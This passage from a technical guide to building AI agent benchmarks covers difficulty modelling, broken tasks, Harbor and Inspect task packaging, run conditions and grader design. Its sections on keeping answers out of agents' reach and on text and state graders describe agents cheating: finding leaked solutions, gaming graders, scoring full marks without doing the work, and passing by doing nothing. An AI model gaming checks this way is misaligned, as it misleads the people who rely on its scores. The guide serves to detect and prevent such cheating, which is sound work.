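where θ (theta) is the agent's ability and b is the task's difficulty, on the same scale. The *discrimination*, a, sets how steeply the chance of success rises as ability increases past the difficulty. A program searches for the values of θ, a and b that best fit the recorded passes and failures.

Suppose the budget-review task has b = 0.5 and a = 1. An agent with θ = 0.5 has ability equal to the task's difficulty, so P = 1/(1 + exp(0)) = 50%. An agent one unit higher, at θ = 1.5, has P = 1/(1 + exp(−1)) = 1/1.368, or 73%. An agent one unit lower has a 27% chance. If a were 2, the stronger and weaker agents would have chances of 88% and 12%, so the task would distinguish them better. Only the difference between θ and b matters, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

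In this formula, θ is the ability of the whole agent, meaning the model together with its harness. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva et al., 2026) replaced θ with the sum of one number for the model and another for the harness. This made it possible to combine leaderboards that had few agents in common, because the same models and harnesses appeared in different pairings.

The number of agents and trials a fit needs depends on how precise the difficulties must be. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, fixed a at 1 and estimated difficulties for 25 benchmarks. For the 21 benchmarks without agents, they picked 12 models, from very weak to very strong, and ran each 4 to 32 times per question. The estimates stayed stable when they left out one model at a time. For the four agent benchmarks, they used existing results from 15 to 66 models,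 with one trial per task, and did not repeat the leave-one-out check. Their conclusion that 12 models are enough therefore applies only to question-and-answer benchmarks.

A rough calculation shows how many agents and trials a task needs. If a = 1 and every agent's ability is known and close to the task's difficulty, the standard error of the difficulty estimate b is about 2/√n after n trials. With 15 trials the error is 0.52, so a 95% interval extends about one unit each way, too wide to reliably distinguish a task that an agent solves half the time from one that it solves 73% of the time. With 60 trials, such as four by each of 15 agents, the error falls to 0.26. In practice the error is somewhat larger, because the abilities must be estimated too and many agents will be far from a given task's difficulty. Adding agents helps more than running the same agent again, because repeated trials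 reflect the same strengths and weaknesses. Estimating a separate value of a for each task takes still more data.

Running many agents to measure task difficulty can be expensive. Ge and colleagues put the average cost of running one agent on SWE-bench Verified at $350 to $500, so 60 runs would cost $21,000 to $30,000. To avoid some of these runs, they trained a program to predict a task's difficulty from its description, reference solution, tests and code repository. On all four coding benchmarks they tried, the program predicted agents' success on new tasks better than each agent's average success rate did. Benchmark builders could use such predictions to sort draft tasks if they have results from similar tasks to train on.

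Ge and colleagues also cite research in which fitted difficulty rose linearly with the logarithm of the time a human takes. If this holds for office work, going from 3 to 10 minutes adds about as much difficulty as going from 10 to 30, so the three levels are roughly evenly spaced. METR's curve has the same shape as the formula above, with the logarithm of human time in place of b.

### Why tasks that models fail include the broken ones

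Builders who want a hard benchmark often write more tasks than they need, run strong models on them, and keep the ones the models fail. This filter also keeps every broken task that nobody can pass.

Suppose 12 of 120 candidate tasks are broken in this way. A model that solves half of the 108 sound tasks fails the other 54 as well as the 12 broken ones, so 12/66 = 18% of its failures come from broken tasks. A model that solves 95% of the sound tasks fails an average of 5.4 of them, and the broken share rises to 12/17.4 = 69% because it still fails all 12 broken tasks. Keeping only tasks that several models fail usually raises the broken share further, because a sound task is dropped if any of the models solves it.

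Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined this problem in the records of Terminal-Bench 3, a benchmark of command-line work. The records covered 639 tasks and 28,801 trials. On 125 of the tasks, no agent had an honest pass, meaning a success in an ordinary trial rather than one in which the agent had instructions to cheat. They sorted the 125 by the available evidence:

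| Finding | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The reference solution failed | 14 |
| Infrastructure faults caused at least half the failures | 8 |
| Agents could pass only by tricking the grader | 4 |
| The evidence did not establish that anyone could solve it | 21 |
| The reference solution passed, and none of these faults appeared | 78 |

Only 78 of the unsolved tasks (62%) therefore qualified as candidates for real difficulty. On one of the other tasks, infrastructure failures ended all 18 ordinary attempts before the agent did any substantive work. Even among the 78 candidates, 53 had only one recorded run of the reference solution. OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro also found faulty tasks.

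Pass rate alone could not have been used to sort the tasks that Terminal-Bench's reviewers rejected by the reason for rejection. Tasks with ambiguous instructions had a mean pass rate of 17% and broken or erratic tasks had 18%, compared with 10% for tasks that were too hard or whose graders were too narrow. These figures are approximate because a language model assigned the reasons by reading the review threads.

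Even a more elaborate item response model cannot distinguish a broken task from an extremely hard one if every agent has failed it. *Efficient SWE Agent Benchmarking via Trajectory-Aware Evaluation* (2026) adds two parameters for each task, a floor for lucky guesses and a *feasibility ceiling*, the highest success rate that even a very able agent could reach. A broken task has a ceiling of zero, but an extremely high difficulty would fit the same failures equally well. Someone has to run the reference solution and read the traces to find out which is right.

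Selecting tasks that certain models failed can also make the benchmark unfair to those models. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes a system that builds benchmarks automatically, warns that the system's tasks could become hard for particular models rather than hard in general. Suppose agents A and B each complete 60 of 120 tasks, including 40 that both complete. If the builders keep only the 60 tasks that A failed, A scores 0% and B scores 20/60 = 33%, although they tied on the full set.

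*APEX-Accounting* (2026) used three models from different companies to find the hardest parts of a pool of 599 tasks, which reduces this bias but does not remove it. Builders can avoid it by leaving the selecting agents out of the published ranking. Builders who include these agents should at least score them on new trials, so that bad luck during selection doesn't count against them.

### Whether to keep tasks that the best agents solve

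Steunebrink (2026), in *How to Create a Benchmark*, argues that tasks should "sit inside the frontier difficulty band", close to the limit of what the best current models can do. The item response formula supports this when the aim is to rank those models. The information from one trial about an agent's ability is a²P(1 − P). With a = 1, this is 0.25 for a task the agent solves half the time, 0.0475 for one it solves 95% of the time, and 0.0099 at 99%. One trial at 50% therefore provides about as much information as five at 95% or 25 at 99%.

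A set of hard tasks can reveal differences between agents that barely affect their overall scores. The strongest models solve about 99% of the 642 tasks in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a corrected version of the software-engineering benchmark, so the paper uses model failures and expert audits to pick a Hard set of 51. The agents built on the models Astra and Gemini tied on the other 591 tasks, but on the Hard set the Astra agent solved 46 and the Gemini agent solved 30. That is a gap of 31 percentage points on the Hard set but only 2.5 points on the whole benchmark. The Hard set still could not separate the top four agents, which would require harder tasks.

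A harder benchmark leaves more room for scores to rise. Pigott (2026) selected 100 programming tasks for *ExpertCrowd-SWE* that were difficult for current models, and seven models scored between 32% and 67%. Before release, each task's reference solution had to earn full marks and an untouched repository had to earn none. This check catches some of the broken tasks that selecting for difficulty tends to bring in.

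However, the office benchmark covers routine assistant work, much of which is easy. If the builders kept only tasks near the limit of current models, the score would no longer measure how well an agent does that work.

Easy tasks also help detect faults. If ten agents have always succeeded at adding an attendee to a meeting and all of them suddenly fail, the calendar server or the grader has probably broken. Failure on a task that agents usually fail would be weaker evidence of a fault.

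A benchmark also needs easy tasks to measure weaker agents. An agent whose ability is three units below a task's difficulty passes 4.7% of the time when a = 1, so a benchmark made up of such tasks could hardly distinguish it from an agent that does nothing. A company choosing between two small, cheap models would learn very little from that benchmark.

A benchmark meant to track progress needs tasks that cover the full range of difficulty without large gaps. Sun, Yu and colleagues proved that if a model improves only within a gap, repeating the trials can't reliably reveal the improvement. After rescaling each benchmark's difficulties to run from 0 to 1, they found that the largest gap in a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified was 0.149. Having more tasks doesn't by itself prevent such gaps, since HumanEval, with 164 problems, had one of 0.165. They also showed that spreading tasks evenly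 across the scale is the safest choice when builders don't know where on it two models will differ.

A benchmark can also stop separating agents because its scoring is too coarse. Hu (2026) found this in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* by rescoring published runs of eight benchmarks. On ALE-Bench, a set of programming-contest problems, the contest scores separated the top ten agents, but all ten tied when Hu counted only whether each run beat the median human. Recording finer results can therefore do more to separate agents than replacing the tasks. This works best when the task produces a quantity that matters, such as the speed of a program. It helps less when the result is either right or wrong, such as whether a meeting is scheduled for Friday at 10:00.

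The case for keeping all three levels is stronger for the office benchmark. Its builders can save money by running fewer trials of level 1 tasks that agents nearly always pass, and they can add a fourth level if level 3 becomes too easy. A benchmark meant only to rank the best models can reasonably drop most of its solved tasks, but it should keep a few to detect faults.

### What to report for each level

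The agent that completed 78 of the 120 office tasks might have results like these:

| Level | Average human time | Tasks | Completed | Solved by no agent so far | Of those, reference solution passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 5 minutes | 40 | 36 (90%) | 0 | – |
| 2 | 5 to 15 minutes | 40 | 27 (68%) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | Over 15 minutes | 40 | 15 (38%) | 6 | 5 |
| All | | 120 | 78 (65%) | 7 | 6 |

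One level 3 task has no working reference solution, as the last column shows. The builders should repair or remove it before publishing the score. For the other unsolved tasks, Lue Chee Lip and colleagues recommend also reporting whether an empty attempt fails, whether agents could reach the necessary tools, whether anyone checked the grader for loopholes, and whether the agents failed at the part meant to be hard.

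Builders should publish the rule for assigning each level, along with how many people were timed on the tasks, how experienced they were and how much their times varied. If the levels come from pass rates, readers need the names of the agents, the number of trials and the date, because later agents may find the same tasks easier.

A task should keep its level as long as that version of the benchmark is in use. If the builders moved every level 3 task to level 1 once agents learned to solve it, the level 3 score would stay low no matter how much the agents improved.

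For tasks that at least one agent solves, the length of the shortest successful attempt adds some detail to the difficulty level. In the Terminal-Bench records, the median length was 24,829 tokens (the word fragments in which models write) for tasks that agents rarely passed and 12,388 for tasks they often passed. Token counts also depend on how wordy a model is, so they can supplement the levels but not replace them.

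Builders can also check the levels against agents' scores. In the office-work part of *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench*, the average score across models fell from 84.6 on easy tasks to 80.3 on medium and 73.1 on hard ones under one agent harness, and from 83.9 to 78.9 and 72.0 under another. If agents score higher on level 3 than on level 2 in one category of the office benchmark, the builders should reread those tasks, since the human times may be wrong or some level 2 tasks may be broken.

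## Packaging tasks so that others can run them

To run the budget-review task, one of the 120 office tasks, another team needs the same calendar, office programs, limits and grader that the original builders used. An open template specifies where each of these goes in the task's files, so outsiders can find them and run the task with ready-made software.

Harbor combines a template of this kind with a program that runs it. The Terminal-Bench team released it in November 2025. *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) describes the developer complaints that led to Harbor, including that running agents in containers was slow and that tools built for one set-up did not carry over to another.

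### One office task as a Harbor package

Harbor's *Overview* defines a task as an instruction, an environment and a test script, all in one directory. The budget-review task would look like this:

```
move-budget-review/
├── task.toml
├── instruction.md
├── environment/
│   ├── Dockerfile
│   └── office-data/
├── solution/
│   └── solve.sh
└── tests/
    └── test.sh
```

**task.toml** holds the settings. A shortened version might read:

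```toml
schema_version = "1.4"

[task]
name = "office-bench/move-budget-review"
version = "1.0.0"

[metadata]
category = "scheduling"
level = 2
memory_floor_mb = 2048

[agent]
user = "assistant"
timeout_sec = 3600

[environment]
docker_image = "office-bench/desktop@sha256:9f2c..."
network_mode = "no-network"
memory_mb = 6144
cpus = 2
```

An outsider can use this file to check whether two teams ran the task under the same conditions. Leaving out a setting can change those conditions. According to Harbor's *Core Concepts*, a task without a memory setting gets the container provider's default, which differs between providers, and a task without a network setting gets full internet access.

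**instruction.md** contains the request to the agent. An outsider can compare it with the grader to check that every requirement being graded is in the instruction. For example, if the grader accepts only emails, "tell the attendees" is too vague, because a calendar invitation would also tell them. The older Terminal-Bench format kept the instruction in the settings file as a long block of text, which Harbor's *Differences from Terminal-Bench* says caused frequent formatting errors.

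**environment/Dockerfile** specifies the container's base system, installs the office programs and copies in the calendar, mailboxes and address book. An outsider can read it to see the starting state, including whether all three attendees are in the address book. In the older format, the container's build files were in the same folder as everything else, and task writers sometimes copied the tests into the container by accident. Harbor's separate folder makes that mistake much harder to make.

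**solution/solve.sh** is the reference solution, a script that moves the meeting and sends the three emails. Running it during testing lets an outsider confirm that the task can be done. Harbor copies it into the container only when an "oracle" agent runs it, so ordinary agents don't see it. The older format allowed only one solution file, but this folder can also hold supporting files. The solution is optional in Harbor, but Quesma's *The Anatomy of a Harbor Task* notes that public benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench require one.

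**tests/test.sh** is the grader. Harbor copies it into the container for the grading step. The script reads the calendar and the mailboxes and writes 1 or 0 to a *reward file*, `/logs/verifier/reward.txt`. An outsider can read the script to see exactly what counts as success. In the older format, a program in Terminal-Bench's code turned the test output into a pass or a fail, so the result depended on code outside the task. The older format also had no partial scores, whereas a Harbor grader can write a fraction, or use `reward.json` to record several numbers, such as one for the meeting and one for the emails.

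Task builders should write only one reward file, either `reward.txt` or `reward.json`. Harbor's *Task Structure*, an older description of the format, says the program looks for `reward.txt` first, while the current documentation says it looks for `reward.json` first. A task that writes both files with different numbers could therefore change its score when someone updates Harbor. Harbor's default average also counts a missing reward as 0, so if the grader crashes, the trial looks like a failure by the agent unless someone counts the missing files separately.

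Regrading also requires the final state. Harbor saves the container's log folder after each trial, so the office builders have `test.sh` copy the final calendar and mailboxes there.

When the builders publish the package, Harbor registers it with a digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. The label "latest" moves to each new release, so a report that cites "the latest version" will point to different tasks once a new version is released. Citing the version number or digest avoids this.

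### What Inspect standardises, and what porting can change

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, divides an evaluation into a dataset of samples, a *solver* that works on them and a *scorer* that grades the results. Inspect Harbor's *Task Format*, which documents a tool for running Harbor packages in Inspect, matches the parts as follows:

| Part | Harbor | Inspect |
|---|---|---|
| One item to solve | Task | Sample |
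| The whole collection | Dataset | Task |
| The request | `instruction.md` | The sample's input |
| The container | `environment/` | Sandbox settings |
| What does the work | Agent | Solver |
| What grades it | `tests/test.sh` | Scorer |

The word "task" is an easy source of confusion, since 120 Harbor tasks become one Inspect task with 120 samples.

Harbor mainly standardises the task package. The grader can use any programming language as long as it writes a number to the expected location, and the task does not depend on Harbor's own software. Inspect mainly standardises the evaluation program. An Inspect benchmark is Python code that produces logs in a common format, and users can swap in another solver or scorer. Its public collection, `inspect_evals`, lets anyone install a benchmark and run it with one command. Harbor is the more natural starting point when each task needs its own container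 and test script, while Inspect suits benchmarks where many samples share one environment and one scoring rule.

The Harbor and Inspect formats both leave the hardest decisions to the benchmark's builders. A Harbor package whose grader always writes a reward of 1 is still correctly formatted, as is an Inspect sample that nobody can solve. Neither format specifies which agent attempts the task.

Moving a benchmark from one framework to the other can therefore change the scores. Inspect Evals' *Terminal-Bench 2.0* reports that three models scored 4.5 to 8.8 percentage points higher in its December 2025 runs than on the official leaderboard. The port used a different agent harness with adapted prompts and gave the grader up to three tries in case of network errors. The models' developers might also have updated them in the seven weeks since the leaderboard runs.

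To check the last explanation, the maintainers ran GPT-5 nano again in Harbor with the original agent. It scored 13.5%, compared with 7.9% on the leaderboard and 12.4% in Inspect. For this model, the gap disappeared without any change of framework. Some of the improvement may be due to chance, since one pass over 89 tasks has a standard error of about 3.6 points at this score. Still, the result shows why a port should be compared with a fresh run of the original. Comparing it with an old leaderboard entry mixes the effect of the port with the effects of everything else that has changed.

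Harbor asks people who convert a benchmark to run the same agent and model several times on both the original and the converted version, publish every score, and check that the two ranges overlap. In the documentation's example, the original runs scored 44.0, 45.5 and 46.1, and the Harbor runs scored 43.8, 45.0 and 45.6. This test is lenient because noisier runs have wider ranges, which overlap more easily.

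A program that runs a package may also ignore or change some of its settings. Inspect Harbor ignores the agent's time limit in `task.toml`. Prime Intellect says its framework, which can also run Harbor tasks, does not yet support the no-network mode. The framework also lets users multiply the time and resource limits. Anyone who publishes a score from a Harbor package should name the program that ran it and any settings that program ignored or changed.

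### Fixing the conditions of a run

| Condition | How to fix it | How a change shows |
|---|---|---|
| Package versions | Install exact versions when building the image | The reference solution fails after a rebuild |
| Container image | Refer to it by content hash | Two teams find different files at the start |
| Random seed | Set it, or generate the data once and store them | Fresh containers contain different data |
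| Clock | Start the office programs on a set date | Tasks fail on certain weekdays |
| Network | Close it, or list the permitted addresses | Traces contain requests to outside sites |
| Memory and processor | State a guaranteed amount and a ceiling | Containers die during trials |
| Time | Set a limit that slow model services can meet | Many trials end exactly at the limit |
| Starting state | Create a new container for every trial | Scores depend on the order of the tasks |

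A container image usually has a name and a tag, such as `ubuntu:latest`, but the image's owner can move the tag to a different image at any time. A content hash is computed from the image itself, so it identifies only that image. *Use Docker Images*, from the documentation for the build tool Taskgraph, recommends the hash for security and reproducibility.

The hash does not help someone who rebuilds the image from the Dockerfile. A Dockerfile that installs "the newest Python" produces a different image next month. The office benchmark therefore lists exact versions in its Dockerfile and also provides the finished image, so outsiders can run the image and read how it was built. Zhu and colleagues also recommend listing tool versions in the agent's instructions, since the agent might otherwise write commands for a different version.

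Installing the grader's packages in advance prevents installation failures during grading. Many Terminal-Bench 2.0 graders install software from the internet after the agent has finished. Inspect Evals found that this occasionally failed, so its port of the benchmark allows retries.

A random seed determines the sequence of numbers a random number generator produces. If a program fills the office mailboxes with invented messages, a fixed seed gives every team the same messages, though the agent may still act differently from one run to the next.

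A container normally takes the time from the machine it runs on, so the clock is easy to forget. The office benchmark sets the date in its calendar and mail programs so that every trial starts on the same Tuesday morning. It leaves the rest of the system on real time because a false date can make programs reject the security certificates they need for encrypted connections.

A clean starting state matters most when tasks share something. If all 120 tasks used one mail server, emails from the first task would still be there during the second. Running each trial in a new container removes leftover files, but doesn't reset anything outside the container. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors and failed to clear correct answers from the processor's memory. A mail server in a new container also takes a few seconds to start, so Harbor can run a health check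 and start the agent only when the server responds.

### How memory and time limits move scores

Resource limits can change benchmark scores by as much as the gaps between leading models. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings with the same Claude model, agent harness and tasks. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the recommended memory and processor time and killed it if it went over. The loosest setting had no limit, and its success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

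When the limit was raised from the strict setting to three times the recommended resources, the share of trials with infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1%, but success did not change by more than chance would explain. Most of the agents that had crashed would not have solved the task anyway. When the limit was then removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points and success rose by almost 4 points. Fewer errors can't account for all of that rise, because agents were also solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

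In one task, which involved fitting a statistical model, some AI models began by installing a large set of data-science packages. Under tight limits, the container ran out of memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the calculation with Python's standard library and needed far less memory. Both approaches are reasonable, but the memory limit determined which one could pass.

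The effect was smaller on SWE-bench. Anthropic tried 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory. The company recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps under 3 percentage points until the configurations are known to match.

It also recommends that builders specify two numbers for each task, a guaranteed amount and a higher ceiling, chosen so that scores at the two levels differ by no more than noise. Harbor's `task.toml` has only one field for memory. The person who runs the task decides whether that number is a guarantee, a ceiling or both, and choosing both recreates the strict setting that had the most errors.

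The office builders work around this. In trial runs, no agent needs more than 2 GB, so they set the guaranteed amount at 2 GB and the ceiling at 6 GB. They run a few agents at both levels to confirm that the scores agree. The ceiling goes in the `memory_mb` line and the guaranteed amount in the metadata. Harbor will not enforce the guaranteed amount, so they have to state it as a requirement in the instructions for running the benchmark.

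Time limits also make scores depend on the speed of the model's servers. Anthropic noticed, but did not formally measure, that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly. Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its resources by Anthropic's method and gives agents eight hours for every task, so the strongest models rarely run out of time. A long limit makes runs more expensive when an agent gets stuck, and a tight one is justified if the benchmark is supposed to measure speed. Changing the limit changes the test, and Terminal-Bench treats changes to an agent's resources as a reason to rerun the trials, not just to regrade them.

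### Internet access and frozen websites

Different evaluators can run the same benchmark with different internet access and not notice. *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, describes a case with SWE-bench Verified. CAISI found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation and ran it with internet access. It learned from other evaluators' published traces that they had run it without.

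Open internet access lets agents find the answers to public benchmarks. CAISI's *Background* cites a test by the company Scale AI, in which blocking Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks, lowered models' performance by about 15%. Terminal-Bench 2.0 allows internet access, so it requires a trace for every passing trial on its leaderboard and gives a score of 0 if the agent found the solution online.

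CAISI now runs its coding evaluations fully offline. In its cybersecurity evaluations, agents can install packages and visit a list of approved sites. Installing packages was the most common use of the internet in its records, so a benchmark can often run offline without much loss if the builders install the packages agents are likely to need beforehand.

Some agent harnesses run inside the container and have to contact their model, so blocking all network access can stop the agent from working. Harbor therefore allows one network policy during installation and another while the agent works, for example one that permits only the model provider's address. If the container provider can't enforce the policy, Harbor won't start the trial.

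Live websites pose a different problem because they change. Zhu and colleagues found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. The graders checked for particular elements in a page's code, but the sites had since altered their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered the score of one agent, UI-TARS, by 28 percentage points. The broken tasks make up 28% of the section, so the agent apparently lost nearly all the credit it could have earned on them. Readers could not tell from the total score which failures were due to the website changes and which were due to the agent.

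Terminal-Bench 1.0 had a task named download-youtube. According to Merrill and Shaw, YouTube kept changing its anti-bot protections, so a solution that worked one day might not work the next.

A frozen copy of a website avoids this. It also lets agents post messages or delete accounts without affecting anyone, and the next trial starts from the original state. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the whole environment when the benchmark is released. But a copy still needs maintenance. They cite earlier work which found that WebArena's websites limited how often agents could send requests, which stopped agents from completing tasks.

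The drawback is that a copy contains only what its builders included. An agent that follows an unusual but sensible link may reach a missing page. The copy also omits pop-ups, redesigns and other nuisances of the real web, so a high score on it doesn't show that an agent can cope with them. CAISI accepts that some tasks need full internet access, or that such access gives the most realistic picture of what a model can do.

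For the office benchmark, frozen copies are better. When a task asks for a restaurant's opening hours, the container includes a copy of the restaurant's website, so the answer stays correct. A benchmark that measures how well agents use today's web has to use live sites, but its scores should include a date. Its builders can run the agents they want to compare on the same days, check each task by hand on those days, and drop broken tasks for every agent. If an outside service goes down, Zhu and colleagues recommend stopping the run and telling the user, so that the outage does not count against the agent.

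### Keeping answers and grading code out of the agent's reach

An agent with a command line can read or change any file its user account has access to. If those files include the answer or the grader, a pass no longer shows that the agent did the task. Zhu and colleagues found that SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, did not fully separate agents from its tests, so an agent could score 100% without completing any job. In *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, Buntz reported in April 2026 that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had obtained near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

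Such cases also occur in ordinary evaluations. Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes a search of CAISI's past traces. It distinguishes *solution contamination* (a model finds information that gives the answer away) from *grader gaming* (a model exploits a gap in the scoring). At least 0.3% of the traces on the hacking benchmark Cybench contained a success due to cheating. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known software vulnerabilities, the figure was at least 4.8%. Even these low rates can distort a comparison, because cheating raises a model's score relative to models that keep to the intended task.

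The simplest defence is to run the agent under an ordinary user account and the grader under one with more rights. `task.toml` can specify both accounts. Harbor also keeps the tests out of the container's image. But by default the grader runs in the container where the agent worked, and it relies on whatever the agent left there.

Since May 2026, builders have been able to put the grader in a separate container. Harbor (2026) explains that the task lists the files the grader needs, and Harbor copies only those into the second container. The agent can't access that container, and the builders can install the grader's software there in advance. But the grader can't inspect anything that wasn't copied, such as a program that was still running, so the office builders have to export the calendar and the mailboxes to files and list both.

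Those files still come from a container that the agent controlled. For stronger protection, the builders can move the calendar and the mail server into a third container, which the agent can use only through its office tools. At the end of the trial, Harbor stops the agent's container, exports the records from the office container and gives them to the grader. The records are trustworthy as long as the agent could not run its own code in the office container, which the builders have to ensure. Not all providers can run several connected containers, which this setup requires.

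CAISI recommends several further measures:

- Prevent agents from editing any file that affects the score.
- Add checks that the agent has not seen. These should test the stated requirements with different values, not introduce new requirements.
- Remove anything from the environment that reveals the solution, such as a project's later history.
- State the rules in the instruction, and include only rules that the evaluators will enforce.
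- Review traces for violations. If violations are common, make the check part of the scoring.
- Document what agents may use, including whether they have internet access.

Rules can be too strict as well as too loose. CAISI used to tell models on CVE-Bench not to look up any information about a vulnerability. Human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the rule forbade a legitimate method. The new rule allows downloading source code but still forbids looking up detailed analyses or ready-made attacks. CAISI found that clearer rules also reduced false alarms when it reviewed the traces.

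## Writing graders that are repeatable and correct

The grader for the budget-review task has to turn a calendar, several mailboxes and the agent's closing message into a pass or a fail. Calling such a grader "reliable" can mean three things. The grader is repeatable if it gives the same verdict every time it runs on the same final state. It is correct if the verdict matches what the agent did, which is called outcome validity. The score is stable if it changes little when the agent repeats the tasks.

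A deterministic grader always gives the same verdict on the same result, but that verdict can be wrong, as when τ-bench's grader passes an agent that does nothing. The agent's results can still vary between runs. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, from Princeton HAL, a project that runs agent benchmarks, reports outcome consistencies between 0.58 and 0.77 for five agents, where 1 would mean the same outcome on every run.

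A model judge that gives a different verdict on 2% of trials when rerun may well be right more often than a fixed rule that always misgrades the same 10%. Builders therefore have to check repeatability and correctness separately for every type of grader.

| Grader | How it decides | Usual false pass | Usual false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-text match | The answer equals a reference | A lucky guess | The right answer in other words |
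| Partial-text match | The answer contains a reference | A list of every possible answer | The right answer in another format |
| State comparison | The final records match the expected ones | Damage outside the checked records | A second correct result |
| Unit and end-to-end tests | The agent's program behaves correctly on chosen cases | A bug in an untested case | A test of something the instruction never asked for |
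| Generated inputs | The program agrees with a reference program on many inputs | Inputs too alike to expose the bug | A harmless rounding difference |
| Numeric score | A measurement passes a threshold | A trick that improves only the measurement | Noise near the threshold |
| Model judge | A language model reads the evidence | A plausible but wrong answer | An unusual but valid answer |

### Matching text

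Text matching suits questions with short factual answers. Suppose an agent has to find out when the next board meeting starts, and the reference answer is "14:30". An agent that answers "2:30 pm" fails under whole-text matching. Builders can prevent most of these false fails by stating the format in the instruction and converting both answers to a common form before comparing them. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of mathematics answers in which unstated assumptions about format lowered measured performance by 5.3%.

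If the reference answer is "14:30", partial-text matching accepts "The meeting starts at 14:30", but it also accepts "The meeting is not at 14:30" and a list of every half-hour in the day. In τ-bench, 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks use text copied from the database as the reference. An agent that prints the entire database without helping any customer passes these tasks and the ones that require no change to the database, so it scores 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

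WebArena used text matching for some tasks and a model judge for others, and Zhu and colleagues found that the combination overstated agents' performance by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. (*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary by Kang, one of the same researchers, gives the lower figure as 1.6.) The matching ignored irrelevant extra text, and the judge accepted an empty reply where the reference answer was "N/A". Another task asked how long a walk followed by a drive would take. The agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judge accepted this total of 53 minutes although the reference answer was 63.

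*WebArena Verified* describes a corrected version of WebArena, based on an audit of all 812 tasks. The new version replaces partial matching with comparisons suited to each type of data and requires agents to return a structured answer with a status code. On the one agent tested, false failures fell by about 11%. Scores from the original WebArena remain uncorrected, so a report has to name the version it used. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the new graders can work from recorded network traffic, which lets outsiders regrade a run without starting the websites.

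The new version has no model judge. ServiceNow's *Removing LLM-Based Evaluation* explains that some instructions now specify the form of the answer, such as a list with a "month" and a "count" for each entry. Others now require different information. In one task, the agent used to report the main criticisms of a product, and now it lists the titles of all reviews with two stars or fewer. A program can check the new answer exactly, but the agent no longer has to decide which criticisms matter. Builders who reword a task this way should check that it still belongs in its category.

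### Comparing the final state

State comparison suits tasks that leave a lasting result, such as a moved meeting or an edited file. The simplest grader for the budget review would compare the whole calendar with a saved copy of the correct one. But if the calendar stores the time of the last edit, no agent could match the copy, and every trial would fail. A grader that checks only the review's start time avoids this problem, but it would pass an agent that deleted all of Friday's other meetings to make room. Zhu and colleagues found this weakness in OSWorld, whose graders check only the parts of the state relevant to the task.

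The office builders therefore list which records must change and which must stay the same, and ignore the rest. They also allow for more than one correct result. If the user asks for "any free hour on Friday", the grader should check that everyone is free at the chosen time, rather than compare that time with one reference time.

When the correct result is an unchanged database, comparing the final database with the expected one provides almost no evidence about the agent. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks. The office benchmark avoids this problem by requiring an explanation whenever the agent should decline.

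A mistake in the expected state causes false fails. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page for the original τ-bench airline set reports known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks. Its page for the remaining 26 tasks lists examples, including expected results that cancel flights against the airline's policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

τ-bench's developers have since repaired many tasks. The project page for *τ-bench* tells users to switch to τ²-bench, which includes fixes to the code. Barres, one of the developers, dates that version to June 2025 and its successor, τ³-bench, to March 2026. The current project page, *tau2 bench*, counts more than 75 task fixes, such as removing incorrect expected actions and clarifying ambiguous instructions. None of these repairs by itself stops an idle agent from passing when the correct result is an unchanged database. Anyone using the current version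 should run such an agent on it first.

The fixes drew on an analysis in *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) that compared successful and failed traces. Each additional deviation in an action that changes data reduced the odds of success by up to 92% on the airline tasks and 96% on the retail tasks. The effect is this large partly because τ-bench grades success mainly by the final database.

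### Testing programs that the agent wrote

When the agent produces a program, the grader can run it. A *unit test* checks one function on a chosen input, and an *end-to-end test* checks a whole workflow. If the task is to write a mail rule that files invoices in a folder, an end-to-end test can send several messages through the mail server and check where they arrive. This test accepts any rule that works, however the agent wrote it.

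False passes come from cases nobody tested. One SWE-bench test for missing data covered only rows where both values were missing, so it passed a fix that raises an error when just one is missing. False failures often come from tests that require something not in the instructions, such as a particular folder name.

Tests can also give different results on the same work. SWE-Lancer's tests have fixed time limits, and Zhu and colleagues warn that running them on a slow machine could change the verdict. Running the grader several times on the same saved state will expose some of these problems.

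Builders can also generate test inputs automatically and compare the output of the agent's program with that of a reference program on each one. KernelBench does this for kernels, which are small programs that run on graphics processors. Its generator varied the numbers in the input, but not the shape of the data or its layout in memory. Zhu and colleagues used the model o3-mini to look for flaws in a sample of kernels and write tests to expose them. After checking these tests by hand, they applied them to a larger published collection of kernels and found that KernelBench had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

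Some generated inputs let incorrect programs pass. One KernelBench function subtracts 2 from each number and replaces negative results with zero. If no input is above 2, the correct output is always zero, and a program that always returns zero passes. The office mail rule has the same problem if none of the random test messages is an invoice.

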